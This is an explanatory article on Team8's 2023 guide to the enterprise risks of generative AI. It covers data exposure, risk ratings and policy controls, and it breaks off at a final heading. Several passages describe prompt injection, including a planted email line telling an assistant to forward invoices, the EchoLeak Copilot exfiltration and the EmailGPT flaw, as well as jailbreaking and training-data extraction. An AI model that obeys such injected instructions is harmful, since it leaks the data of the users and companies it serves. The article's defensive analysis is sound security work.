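# Team8's 2023 guide to the enterprise risks of generative AI and ChatGPT

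## Who wrote the guide and what problem it addressed

*Generative AI and ChatGPT Enterprise Risks* is a 34-page guide to the risks a company takes on when its staff use generative artificial intelligence at work. Team8, an Israeli venture group, published it in April 2023 with the CISO Village, a community of corporate security chiefs that Team8 runs. The guide is for chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for protecting a company's data and systems. Gadi Evron (2023) announced the paper on April 18 in a Team8 post, *A CISOs Guide*, and gave its main conclusion, that the risks "can be managed". Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Poised to Expose Corporate Secrets* (2023) reported the same day that the guide rated four of the risks high and called the risks manageable provided that a company puts proper safeguards in place.

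### How the technology handles a company's data

Generative AI (GenAI) is software that produces text, code or images in response to a request. Evron's examples were ChatGPT, which mainly writes text; Midjourney, which makes images; and Copilot, which writes code. ChatGPT uses a large language model (LLM), which is a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It writes an answer piece by piece, at each step computing what is likely to come next given everything before it.

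A prompt is everything a user or program sends to the model, including pasted contracts and attached spreadsheets. Sometimes software assembles the prompt while the user hardly notices. An example in IANS Research's *8 Ways to Mitigate ChatGPT and Generative AI Risks* (2023) is GitHub Copilot, which has to analyze a programmer's existing source code before it can suggest more. Other software sends prompts and receives answers through an interface called an API. A company may therefore be sending data to an LLM even if nobody on its staff has ever opened ChatGPT, because a supplier's mail program or customer-service tool forwards text through the API.

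Many of the worries of early 2023 depended on the difference between training a model and using it. During training, the developer runs text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers (the "weights") to improve its predictions. The developer then stops training and releases the model. When somebody uses it, the model computes an answer from the prompt and its existing weights, which do not change. ChatGPT's users could see this because the system's "knowledge" ended in September 2021, as the University of Illinois' *Digital Risk Management* page warned them, even though people had been typing newer facts into it since its release.

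Contrary to some press reports, the guide said that LLMs "cannot update themselves in real-time", a line Bloomberg quoted. A secret in one person's prompt therefore cannot pass straight into the model and appear in a stranger's answer. The guide added that this may not hold for future versions. A supplier can store prompts and use them to train its next model, and whether it does so depends on the terms of the account. In June 2023, according to IANS Research, OpenAI did not use data from ChatGPT's enterprise plans to improve its models, but it could retrain on data from consumer plans, including ChatGPT Plus, so an employee's paid Plus subscription did not guarantee confidentiality.

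IANS Research also asked how the supplier keeps the stored copy of a company's data and whether a user can have it deleted, which European data protection law may require. The guide is right about real-time updating, which resolves one concern, but the company's data is still on someone else's servers.

### Staff ahead of the rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million monthly users. Many of them used it at work. In its summary of the guide, the cybersecurity company Istari mentions its use for writing code, communications and streamlining business processes. Employees needed only a browser and a free account, so a new tool could spread through a company without the purchase order or installation through which a security team normally hears about new software. Security people now use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that employees use for work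 without the company's approval.

Some of what employees typed into ChatGPT was sensitive. Enterprise AI World's *ChatGPT Cyber Risks* says that many users, especially in companies, wrongly assumed their exchanges were confidential because they were productive and could even feel intimate. ISACA's *Using Security Controls to Mitigate Privacy Risk When Employees Use ChatGPT* cites the data-security company Cyberhaven, which found that 11 percent of the content employees gave to ChatGPT included sensitive data. Cyberhaven also counted 199 uploads of confidential business information and 173 of customer data per 100,000 employees, though ISACA does not give the period these counts cover. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, so it had a reason to publicize the numbers. But leaks did happen at Samsung, where three engineers put confidential material into ChatGPT, including semiconductor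 code they wanted to check for errors.

Some organizations prohibited ChatGPT in the workplace. Enterprise AI World's *Generative AI Risk Management Frameworks and Best Practices* names JPMorgan as one of them. The same article quotes research in which 67 percent of senior IT leaders were prioritizing generative AI for their business within the next 18 months, so a security chief who wanted a ban could expect colleagues to object. Evron said many CISOs felt pressure to enable GenAI broadly but understood that doing so indiscriminately could create wide-ranging risks. Risk executives outside the security department were also worried. When Gartner (2023) surveyed 249 of them in the second quarter of the year, generative AI was the second most frequently named emerging risk and appeared in the top ten for the first time. The survey measured executives' concerns, which in the spring of 2023 were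 bound to include ChatGPT regardless of the harm it was doing.

Evron argued that security chiefs should help the business adopt the technology. They had been slow to adopt the internet, the cloud, smartphones and social media, and he saw GenAI as an opportunity for them to become "business enablers". Feng, Bouckaert and Rohland (2023) made the same argument that December in *How Chief Information Security Officers can help organizations unlock the potential of generative AI*, written for the World Economic Forum.

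Evron wrote that many of the risks exist in any cloud or machine-learning technology, and that a company's existing policies should cover them. He thought those policies lacked an assumption of wide use, including by people without technical training. That seems to be what was new. A policy on cloud software can assume that a few specialists choose and configure each service, so it is of little help when an accountant pastes a draft earnings report into a chat window to improve the wording.

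Four questions, which Evron presented as the ones CISOs were asking, set the guide's agenda:

- Who in the organization is using the technology, and for what purpose?
- How can the company protect its data when employees interact with GenAI?
- How can it manage the security risks of the underlying technology?
- How should it balance security against the value the technology offers?

Team8's press release, *New Report Supported by Hundreds of Security Leaders Uncovers Enterprise Risks*, lists the same four questions as ones CISOs *should* be asking in order to write a policy. Evron cites no survey showing that CISOs were asking them, but they are sensible questions either way. Until a company knows who uses GenAI and for what, it cannot tell which accounts need better terms or which data is at risk. The question about data concerns leaks that a well-meaning employee can cause without any attacker,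 while attackers can exploit weaknesses in the technology itself even when every employee is careful. The question about value makes a company consider what it would lose by banning GenAI, so a ban has to be justified like any other control.

Company rules for generative AI did not quickly catch up with its use. Laura Robinson, who directs a program for CISOs of Fortune 1000 companies at the RSA Conference, reported after a 2024 survey that these CISOs still thought adoption could easily outpace a company's risk management. By December 2025, 86 percent of organizations were piloting, scaling or extensively deploying generative AI, according to Meghan Hollis (2025) in *FAQs Evolving Insights on AI Risk and Governance for CISOs*.

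### Team8 and the CISO Village

Team8 is a venture firm that invests in companies founded by others and also builds its own in cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, data, financial technology and related fields. Team8 says its leadership includes former leaders of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's technology and intelligence agency. Evron was its "CISO-in-residence", a security executive attached to the firm.

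The CISO Village connects Team8 with large companies. Ross Young (2025), in *The Prompt That Could Break Your Business*, a post on Team8's site, calls it an invite-only community whose members collaborate and share intelligence. The post announced a new Village paper of the same name, in which Young, Wilder and colleagues (2025) say that members discuss trends and needs in confidence. Members also help Team8 "to identify real pain points" and understand what large organizations require, and in return they are "first in line" for products that Team8's portfolio companies build to meet those needs. The arrangement gives Team8 market research among the executives who buy security software, along with an early customer list, and it gives members a say in what the portfolio companies build.

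### Authors, contributors and endorsers

The guide credits two authors from Team8, Evron and chief innovation officer Bobi Gilburd. Its listed contributors include the security executive Sounil Yu and David B. Cross. Cross and Evron (2023) covered the same questions in *Generative AI and ChatGPT Enterprise Risks*, a 20-minute talk that shared the guide's title. They gave it at a summit held by SANS, a security training organization, whose program named Cross as CISO of Oracle Cloud.

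In its press release headline, Team8 cited the support of "hundreds of security leaders" for the guide, while Bloomberg reported that dozens of CISOs of US companies were listed as contributors. The figures are compatible because they count different things. Team8 names the Village as co-author and describes it as a community of hundreds, so the larger figure is the size of its membership. Nothing in the release shows that hundreds of people read or approved a draft. Bloomberg's dozens contributed something, and the two people named at the top are responsible for the text. The Village's 2025 paper has similar credits, with ten people named on its credits page, the first of them Young, who was by then Team8's CISO-in-residence. It is fair to call the guide the work of two Team8 executives with advice from a substantial group of practicing security chiefs, which is respectable for a practical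 handbook but well short of a consensus of the profession.

Ann Johnson, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, helped draft the guide, according to Bloomberg, which does not say which passages she worked on. Asked about it, a Microsoft spokesperson said only that the company encourages "transparent discussion of evolving cyber risks". The 2025 paper carries a disclaimer that contributions do not represent the contributors' employers, and Johnson's part in the guide is best read the same way, as the involvement of a well-informed individual whose employer has a stake in the subject.

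The other was Michael Rogers, a retired admiral who had headed the US National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Bloomberg reported his endorsement of the guide and mentioned those two former posts, but not that he was an operating partner at Team8 and a contributor to the findings, which Team8 disclosed in its press release. His endorsement was therefore not an outside opinion. His quoted statement about a "historic opportunity" to affect regulation follows a sentence in Evron's post almost word for word, and the statement the release attributes to Gilburd matches another sentence of the post exactly. Such overlap is common in press releases, but it means the quotations are evidence of little beyond Team8's position.

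### What the interests do and do not imply

Team8 gains when its portfolio companies sell security products. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, and was adding chatbot features to its Bing search engine and Microsoft 365 office software. Both companies stood to gain if large firms adopted generative AI, and Team8 stood to gain more if those firms worried about the risks. Firms have little reason to buy GenAI security products if they think the technology is harmless or have successfully banned it, so the market for these products depends on firms judging the risks serious but manageable. The guide was also useful to other sellers, such as the security vendor Talon, which offered it as a white paper on a page that also promoted the kind of product Talon sold.

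None of this makes the verdict wrong, and parts of the guide are hard to explain as salesmanship alone. The guide rated the exposure of confidential data as a high risk, which an investor in OpenAI would probably not have welcomed. It also warned about third-party applications when Microsoft was adding chatbots to its own. The statement that LLMs do not update themselves in real time was convenient for OpenAI, but it was correct, and anyone who knows how these models work can check it. The contributing CISOs also had reasons to be frank, since they would have to answer for a leak at their own companies, although as Village members they could expect early access to products that addressed such risks.

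Team8's commercial interests matter more where the guide relies on judgment. The guide calls the risks "manageable" but doesn't support this with measurements. Whether they are manageable depends on which safeguards a company can afford and how well they work, and Team8, which invests in safeguards, has reason to be hopeful about both. That claim deserves more scrutiny than the technical explanations.

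### How the guide is organized

Most of the guide covers enterprise risks, the threats behind them and their possible impact. Team8's press release lists data privacy, copyright and confidentiality, the "behavioral responsibilities" of AI, misinformation, and the evolution of threat actors, meaning how attackers change once they have these tools. The guide rates each risk. It also covers threat modeling, a standard exercise in which a security team works out what could go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it and how, so that it can decide where to put its defenses. Other parts cover engaging legal, engineering and other internal teams and developing a policy, for which the guide includes a template.

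Evron and Gilburd offer three routes through the 34-page guide, for readers who want to understand the threats, talk to stakeholders, or write a policy. The second route reflects how little of the problem a CISO controls, since lawyers negotiate the supplier's terms, engineers connect the API, and business unit heads decide whether a tool is worth having. Later advice gave this shared responsibility more prominence. In 2025, Young and colleagues opened their recommendations with a steering committee on which legal, privacy, finance and product leaders vote alongside security, and added that the CISO need not lead it. Hollis went further and wrote that companies often expect CISOs to govern AI in ways that go beyond their role.

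## How to sort and rate the risks

The guide sorts the risks of generative AI into categories and rates each category high or medium. The table follows Lawton's list in *Generative AI Has Its Risks, But the Sky Isn’t Falling*, an article for the trade site Dark Reading, and adds one category that only Istari reports. "SaaS" is software that a supplier runs and rents out over the internet.

| Risk | Rating | How it can hurt a company |
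|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and confidentiality | High | Staff send secrets or customer data to an outside supplier |
| Enterprise, SaaS and third-party security | High | An attacker takes over an application that has access to company accounts |
| AI behavioral vulnerabilities | High | Hostile text makes a model act against the wishes of its user or operator |
| Legal and regulatory | High | The company breaks privacy law or another rule |
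| Software security vulnerabilities | High (Istari only) | AI tools have the flaws of any software, plus some of their own |
| Threat actor evolution | Medium | Criminals use AI for phishing, fraud and impersonation |
| Copyright and ownership | Medium | Someone disputes the company's right to use or own what the model produced |
| Insecure code generation | Medium | Programmers ship generated code that an attacker can exploit |
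| Bias and discrimination | Medium | A tool treats applicants or customers unfairly |
| Trust and reputation | Medium | Customers lose confidence in the company |

The accounts differ on how many risks the guide rated high. Bloomberg counted four. Lawton listed four as "among" the high ones, which allows for the fifth that Istari lists, a flaw in an AI tool. The difference matters little in practice, because such a flaw is one way an attacker gets into a third-party application, and the accounts agree that the guide rated that risk high.

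A more important gap is that none of these accounts rates the risk of wrong answers, although Team8's press release listed misinformation. Gartner's list of six ChatGPT risks, which appeared in Campus Technology's *The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023), began with fabricated and inaccurate answers, including citations of legal cases that do not exist. A company that worked only from the ten categories above could easily forget to ask who checks the output.

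### How each risk turns into a loss

A company can suffer legal harm from putting text into a chatbot even if no competitor ever reads it. When an employee pastes in an unsigned contract to have it shortened, the chatbot's supplier receives a copy, and that alone may be a breach if the company promised the other party confidentiality. Thomson Reuters' *Risks of unleashing generative AI on company data* (2023) warns of this and adds that training a system entirely in-house does not necessarily avoid the problem, since the company may also have agreed to limits on how it uses the data. It also mentions leaked trade secrets and the loss of legal privilege, which keeps a lawyer's advice out of an opponent's hands.

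Third-party applications are dangerous because of the permissions they hold. An assistant that summarizes email needs access to the mailbox and may also have permission to send messages. In the guide's example, which Bloomberg quoted, an attacker who compromises an application built on a GenAI API gains access to the user's email and web browser. The attacker doesn't need the employee's password, because the employee has already given the application access. From the mailbox, the attacker can read old messages, write to colleagues in the employee's name and request password resets for other services.

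Prompt injection can produce the same result without anyone breaking into the application. An LLM receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to read as one run of text, and it has no fully dependable way to tell which parts it should obey and which it should only read. An attacker might email the company a message with a line telling the assistant to find recent invoices and forward them. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model processes that line with the rest. If it follows the instruction, it uses a permission it legitimately has. Istari also describes jailbreaking, in which attackers get a model to do things its developer has restricted, and gives the example of a chatbot that attackers trick into giving other companies malicious results.

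Even an ordinary task can create legal risk when it involves personal data. For example, a company collects customers' addresses to deliver goods, and an employee pastes a list of complaints, with names, into a free chatbot to sort them by subject. Under European law, the company needs a lawful basis for that use and a suitable contract with any supplier that processes the data for it. A free consumer account is unlikely to include such a contract. If a customer later asks the company to erase her data, the company has to deal with a copy it does not control. According to Bloomberg, the guide warned that private data would be very difficult to erase from these tools.

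Insecure code is harder to notice because it usually works. For example, a programmer might ask for a function that looks up a customer by name, and the model might return one that inserts whatever the visitor types directly into a database command. The function finds the right record for every ordinary name, but if an attacker types a fragment of database code instead, the database runs it and returns the whole customer table. Programmers made this mistake, known as SQL injection, long before LLMs existed, so code written by people needs checking too. The New Zealand government's guidance site, Digital.govt.nz, tells agencies not to trust generated code until quality control has shown it to be free of errors.

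Using generated output carries two ownership risks. The output may resemble someone's protected work closely enough for that person to sue. The company may also be unable to stop a rival from copying a generated logo or manual, since US copyright protects only what a human author contributed.

Some of the medium risks have little to do with the company's own use of GenAI. Criminals can use an LLM to write better phishing emails whether or not their target has banned ChatGPT. Bias also predates GenAI. The example in the CISO Village's 2025 paper, by Young and colleagues, is an Amazon recruiting tool, not a chatbot, that marked down resumes containing words such as "women's".

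The categories also overlap, because some are causes and others are consequences. Prompt injection, for example, is an attack that may lead to a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. If an injected instruction makes an assistant leak customer records, the incident belongs under behavioral vulnerabilities, data privacy, legal compliance and reputation. A company that scored each category separately and added up the scores would count that leak four times.

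*Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, a January 2026 research briefing by van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, avoids some of this by tracing risks to the components of a GenAI system where they arise, from training data through prompts to decisions about using the output. According to an MIT Sloan article on the briefing, the main division is between "embedded" risks, which come with the model a company adopts, and "enacted" risks, which come from the company's own choices about configuration, permissions and use. This is more useful for deciding who should act, because a company cannot retrain its supplier's model but can refuse to let it send email.

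### Can a model pass one user's secret to another?

The guide was right that LLMs did not update themselves in real time, but it went too far in describing this as "effectively debunking" the fear that one user's input could turn up in another's answer. Suppose a programmer pastes 200 lines of her company's source code into a consumer chatbot account and asks the chatbot to find a bug.

The model doesn't learn anything while answering, so if a user gives it her code, it won't have learned any of that code to repeat to a stranger who asks about her company a minute later. The guide's argument covers only this case.

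But the supplier also stores her code. TechTarget's *Generative AI security risks* reports that OpenAI's standard policy is to keep records for 30 days to check for abuse, even for users who turn off their chat history. If she leaves the history on, anyone who steals her password can open the conversation and read the code. According to Digital.govt.nz, some other applications keep what users type for training without letting them opt out, and often provide no way to delete it.

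Months later, the supplier may train a new model on stored conversations, an exception the guide itself notes. A model usually can't recite a text it was trained on, since most training text leaves only a faint trace in the weights, but it can reproduce some passages word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's contact details and some passages that appeared in only one training document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 10,000 memorized examples from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. An attacker who wanted this programmer's 200 lines would have a much harder job than the researchers, who were looking for any memorized text. The risk from later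 training is real, but it's probably small for any single pasted file.

A fault in the service can expose the code much sooner. On March 20, 2023, four weeks before the guide came out, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some people could see the titles of other users' conversations. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the company blamed a bug in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored data quickly. Under certain conditions, the library returned one user's data in response to another user's request. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's chat history if both people were active at about the same time. The bug may have revealed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and last four digits of the card numbers of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

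If our programmer had opened a new chat on the morning of that incident by pasting in her code, a stranger could have seen it within minutes, even though no model had learned anything from it. The guide's argument about training is true, but it would not have protected her.

Connected applications can also expose data. Many companies give a chatbot a searchable store of documents, and the software copies relevant passages into the prompt when somebody asks a question. A file added to the store can appear in a colleague's answer minutes later, again with no change to the weights. Young and colleagues mention chatbots of this sort that gave employees access to salary and HR data. If the programmer's code goes into such a store, the store's access rules determine who can see it. Deleting the original may not be enough. IAPP's *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* advises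 companies to ask whether a supplier also deletes the "embeddings", the numerical versions of a text used for searching, and whether it keeps each customer's data separate.

To its credit, the guide still rated data exposure high. A CISO would have got the right idea from reading that rating along with the argument, but not from remembering only the word "debunking".

### How often staff put data at risk

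The 199 confidential uploads per 100,000 employees that ISACA cites from Cyberhaven all occurred in one week, February 26 to March 4, 2023. At that rate, a firm of 5,000 people would have about ten a week, or roughly 500 a year. Employees uploaded source code 159 times per 100,000 employees, or about eight times a week in the same firm. The figures are dated, since ChatGPT was three months old at the time, but they show that even a medium-sized company could expect such uploads routinely.

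Later counts are higher, though they measure different things. SecurityInfoWatch's *GenAI's Data Privacy Paradox* cites the security company Harmonic, which found sensitive corporate information in one of every 12 employee prompts. IDM's *How GenAI Is Changing Enterprise Security Risks* reports a finding by another security company, Netskope, that the amount of data companies sent to generative AI applications rose 30-fold in a year. The sensitive data included source code, passwords and keys, but the 30-fold figure covers all the data, most of which may have been harmless.

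Palo Alto Networks found that GenAI traffic grew by more than 890 percent in 2024, while incidents in which monitoring software flagged sensitive data on its way to a GenAI tool "more than doubled". If the two figures are comparable and the incidents did not grow much beyond double, employees leaked less relative to how much they used the tools, even though the total rose. They may have been slowly learning what not to paste, or they may have moved on to tasks with less sensitive data.

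All these companies sell protection against leaks. Academic evidence is scarcer and relies on people's own reports. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in 2024. A third of them used a chatbot at least once a week. Up to a third of these regular users behaved in ways that could enable an attack, such as giving the chatbot files from sources they did not control. A quarter of the regular users had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, often out of curiosity or for fun. Most said they did not share sensitive data, and about half said they removed identifying details first, but a few had typed in passwords. Most did not know that suppliers could train on their conversations or that users could opt out.

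The survey covered adults in general rather than employees at work, and people tend to understate behavior they know is careless. Still, it suggests that most users are fairly careful and that a small minority creates the worst exposures, which a company average such as Cyberhaven's cannot show. It also suggests that the guide's concern about staff without technical training was justified, since so many users did not know basic facts about what happens to their text.

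### Have the ratings held up?

The high rating for data exposure remains justified. In its 2026 report, Netskope still calls the surge in data exposure the most immediate risk specific to generative AI. Netskope has a commercial interest in that claim, but all the counts cited above are consistent with it.

The ratings for third-party applications and behavioral vulnerabilities look even better, because much of the evidence for them came after the guide. In 2024 Black Duck's *CyRC Advisory Prompt Injection EmailGPT* described an email-writing assistant that anyone with access to the service could manipulate with a malicious prompt. Its developers did not respond within 90 days, and Black Duck advised companies to remove it immediately. In a more serious case in 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's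 internal data. The recipient did not have to click on anything, because Copilot could pick up the email as background material while answering an unrelated question. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, before the researchers made it public. Splunk's *When AI Joins the Chat* lists EchoLeak's severity as 9.3 out of 10, which is rated critical.

In EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated, hostile text took control of a model that already had access to the company's data. The attack combined two of the risks that the guide rated high.

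The medium rating for insecure code is harder to defend. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 LLMs 80 programming tasks, each of which a programmer could complete safely or with a known type of weakness. The models produced the weakness in 45 percent of cases. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was hardly any safer.

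Veracode sells code scanning, and it deliberately chose tasks that are easy to code insecurely, so its 45 percent figure can't be applied to all AI-written code. The study also had no human programmers for comparison, and companies now use stronger models than those it tested. The biggest changes since 2023 are in how much code AI writes and how closely people read it. In 2023, Copilot mostly suggested a few lines, which a programmer read before accepting. AI agents now write and run whole features, so the same error rate per line would expose customers to many more flaws and give reviewers less chance of catching them. "High" would be a better rating today for a company that sells software or runs its own customer systems, though a firm whose staff use ChatGPT for the occasional spreadsheet formula can leave the risk at medium.

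### What a high or medium label leaves out

A general rating can't account for that difference between the two firms. Security teams normally judge a risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and the accounts of the guide report neither figure for any category. The *CISO AppSec Guide* from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, gives SQL injection as an example. The flaw gets a high technical rating wherever it occurs, but it may do severe harm in a system that holds passwords and only minor harm in one that holds market research.

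More precise scores have the same weakness. EmailGPT's flaw received a medium score of 6.5 out of 10. In its advisory, Black Duck says an attacker could cause direct financial losses by sending repeated requests to the AI provider, which charges for each one, and could also take the service down. But the scoring formula doesn't count financial losses, and Black Duck entered the effect on availability as none. The score would therefore understate the risk to a company with a large API bill.

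Some invented figures show how misleading a risk label can be. Suppose a firm of 5,000 people has ten confidential uploads a week, or 520 a year. If one upload in 10,000 leads to a loss of $2 million, the expected loss is $104,000 a year, enough to justify substantial spending on prevention. If the rate is one in a million, the expected loss is $1,040 a year, which would not pay for a day of training. Both cases fit under "high", and no published count of uploads shows which rate is closer to the truth, because the counts don't cover what happens after the data leaves the company. If the same firm also has a 5 percent chance each year of a $5 million breach through generated code, that "medium" risk has an expected cost of $250,000 a year, more than twice the higher of the two "high" estimates.

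In a passage quoted in Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, Evron and Gilburd recommend that each company set up working groups to evaluate the risks and put in place guardrails "specific to their environment". They did not intend their labels to replace that evaluation. The ratings give a reasonable order in which to start examining the risks, but each company has to supply its own numbers.

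## How to turn the ratings into a policy and controls

Once a company has its own estimates, it has to decide what staff may do with which tools. Istari gives most of the guide's procedure in order. The CISO first checks whether existing policies cover the risks and updates them where they don't, then works with the company's AI team, if there is one, and with working groups from other departments. The company then decides how to use AI based on its risk appetite, meaning how much possible loss it will accept in return for the benefits. It also requires staff to follow certain practices, including awareness training. Evron adds threat modeling, which fits best just before the decision because a company needs to describe a risk before it can sensibly accept it.

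### Rules for people who are not specialists

Checking the existing policies first saves work. A company that already forbids staff to send customer data to unapproved suppliers doesn't need a second rule for chatbots. But it probably lacks a rule that a non-technical employee can follow, which is why Evron wanted new policies that assume wide use.

An engineer would understand an instruction not to submit confidential data to systems that retain it, but a recruiter who wants to shorten a reference letter may not think of the letter as data or know that the chatbot's supplier keeps a copy. She could more easily follow a rule to use only the assistant on the company's start page, and never for documents marked "confidential", because she would only have to recognize a page and a label. For the same reason, it's better for an administrator to choose the privacy settings once than for thousands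 of employees to have to find them.

Threat modeling is more technical. The team diagrams how data moves through a system and asks what could go wrong at each point. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends including engineers, testers and product owners as well as security analysts. It also describes STRIDE, a common checklist of six threats: false identities, altered data, people denying what they did, leaks, outages, and users gaining powers they should not have. Companies often do this late. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe developers putting AI agents into production before anyone has modeled the threats, though they base this on conversations with security teams rather than a survey.

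### What each control prevents

Istari lists three practices from the guide: opting out of having prompts used to train models, accepting the supplier's 30-day data retention, and giving all employees risk awareness training.

Opting out only affects later training, so it does nothing about text the supplier has already used to train a model. The supplier also still receives and stores each prompt, which a stolen password or a bug like ChatGPT's in March 2023 could expose. On consumer accounts, each employee has to change the setting, and the company has no good way to check that they have.

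Accepting 30-day retention is more a decision to live with a risk than a safeguard, although the time limit does help. If a firm uploads ten confidential items a week and the supplier deletes each after 30 days, the supplier holds about 43 of them at any time. A supplier that never deleted anything would hold 520 after a year. The limit doesn't help if a thief is already in the system, and it doesn't cover copies in other suppliers' products.

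Since the guide came out, business plans have made it easier to keep company data out of model training. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, tells them that business and enterprise tools turn training off by default and come with contractual assurances that the supplier will not train on customer data. Those assurances cover only the accounts the company has bought, and the Cyber Readiness Institute (2026) warns that confidential information is at higher risk when employees put it into publicly accessible tools.

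The Illinois ARDC advises lawyers to find out how long a supplier keeps information after the lawyer deletes it and after the service ends. In *GenAI tools in the workplace*, the Australian privacy regulator (OAIC) tells organizations to restrict both training on their data and retention of it where they can, even on enterprise licenses. Some suppliers now offer business customers "zero retention", meaning they do not keep prompts and answers after processing them. This is better than the 30-day retention companies had to accept in 2023, but an application between the employee and the model may still keep its own copy.

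A company can also run a model on its own computers, an option Istari does not include in its list of practices. The Illinois ARDC considers self-managed tools a safe option for highly sensitive client information, given enough planning and support, but "not risk free". The company takes on security work that a supplier would otherwise do, and the model can still follow hostile instructions or reveal salary data to an employee who shouldn't see it. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, add that smaller organizations may lack the resources to run their own model, and that staff may keep using public tools if they find them more useful.

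Training can prepare staff for situations that no filter covers, but it depends on people remembering it when they are in a hurry. OAIC describes a company, CarCover, that responded to an incident by training staff regularly and adding technical measures to stop uploads of personal information. That combination is sensible because the technical measures still work when someone forgets the training. Internal Auditor's *A Guide to Gen AI* suggests making training a condition of access to the company's AI tools, which at least gives employees a reason to finish it.

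### An illustration: 400 developers want a coding assistant

The firm and numbers in this example are invented. The firm sells payroll software and has 5,000 employees, 400 of them developers. The developers want an assistant that can read the whole code base, suggest changes and run commands.

The CISO starts with the firm's existing policies. One requires a security review of every new supplier, and another requires a colleague to read each code change before release. Neither covers a developer who signs up with a personal account, or an assistant that opens files nobody chose to show it. The firm also has no rule for people outside engineering, such as a finance analyst who has been asking a free chatbot to write spreadsheet scripts.

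Other departments then find problems the CISO could not have known about. The lawyers point out that several customers' contracts require notice before a new supplier handles their data. An engineer admits that some test files contain real salaries and that an old configuration file contains a database password. The assistant could send any of these to its supplier while debugging.

For the threat model, the team looks at the data leaving the firm and the data coming in. The assistant can leak the password and the salaries. It may also read hostile instructions in the documentation of a public software library and, because it can run commands, carry them out. The code it writes may work but still be unsafe. The team decides to change the password and remove it from the code base, and to replace the salaries with made-up ones, both of which are worth doing even if the firm never buys the assistant.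 It also decides to make developers approve the assistant's commands and to scan generated code for flaws.

Now the firm can compare its options.

| | Permit | Restrict | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Developers choose any assistant and account | Developers use one approved assistant on a business plan, without access to customer data | Nobody uses an assistant |
| Where the code goes | To several suppliers, some of which may train on it | To one supplier whose contract rules out training | To personal accounts, if developers ignore the rule |
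| Hostile text in a library | The assistant may act on it unchecked | A developer has to approve the command | The attack fails unless someone uses an assistant secretly |
| Records after an incident | Few | Logs of prompts and answers | None of any secret use |
| Benefit to developers | Immediate | Most of it, after some weeks of preparation | None officially |

A firm that handles salaries would probably restrict the use of generative AI. A company whose code is all public could reasonably allow more use, and a weapons manufacturer might block outside services and run its own model.

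How well blocking works depends mostly on how many developers ignore it. Suppose a developer on a personal account creates five times as much risk as one on the approved assistant, and all 400 developers would use the approved assistant if they had it. Blocking is then less risky than providing the approved assistant only if fewer than 80 developers work around the ban. The total risk would be half as high if 40 did, and two and a half times as high if 200 did. A ban on coding assistants is easier to enforce than a ban on chatbots, because a coding assistant needs access to code on machines the firm controls, while anyone can type a question into a phone.

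The policy can be short, but it should cover which assistant and account to use, which parts of the code base are off limits, who approves commands, who checks the code, and whom to tell after a mistake. It should also give the finance analyst an approved chatbot, or he will probably keep using the free one. In training, the developers could practice spotting a hostile instruction planted in a dummy library, while the analyst mainly needs to know which files he must not paste into a chatbot. Van der Meulen and colleagues, who interviewed 62 data and technology executives, recommend that companies keep an inventory of their GenAI systems, make someone accountable for each, and log prompts and outputs.

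### Permissive and strict rules for financial firms

*Framework of an Acceptable Use Policy for External Generative AI* (2023) has sample wording that companies can use besides the guide's template. It was published five months after the guide by FS-ISAC, an organization through which financial firms share information about cyber threats. The framework prints a permissive and a stringent version of each rule side by side.

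The permissive version lets all employees use approved systems from company devices and log in with their company identity. Before they share anything, they must consider removing company references and limiting or disguising personal data, and the firm "strongly encourages" them to check the output. The stringent version forbids employees to access generative AI from any company device or log in with a company identity. They may not share personal data or the company's internal intellectual property, and they must check every answer by hand and not use any they doubt.

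The access rule could backfire. An employee who still wants an answer would have to use a personal phone and account, where the company has no business contract and very little chance of seeing what happens. The stringent version also commits the company to monitoring use, which the access rule could make harder.

FS-ISAC reports the disagreement about bans without taking a side. Some people want to block external systems because nobody has properly vetted them, while others think teaching safe use is more secure because employees will find ways around a block. Internal Auditor also expects overworked employees to turn to personal accounts, and Nirschl and colleagues expect them to switch to other tools. These predictions are plausible, but FS-ISAC gives no figures for either side, and Nirschl and colleagues did not measure how many people evade bans. In the invented firm, whether blocking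 was safer depended on how many people evaded the ban.

A ban can also give a company time to build an approved alternative. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and launched its own corporate interface in August 2024, according to IBM's *Four ways your organization can lower the security risk from shadow AI*. Such an interface passes employees' requests to outside models and can warn employees about sensitive text or block it. IBM has a platform of this kind, so it has a reason to recommend the approach, but an approved alternative does remove much of employees' motive to work around a ban.

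FS-ISAC's advice on code is less useful for the invented firm. Both versions tell employees to replace variable names with generic ones before sharing code. Employees can do that for 20 lines in a chat window, but it is impractical when an assistant reads the entire code base, even though the framework explicitly covers GitHub Copilot. For these tools, the firm has to rely on the contract and on limits to what the assistant can open.

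### Do staff with a policy know more?

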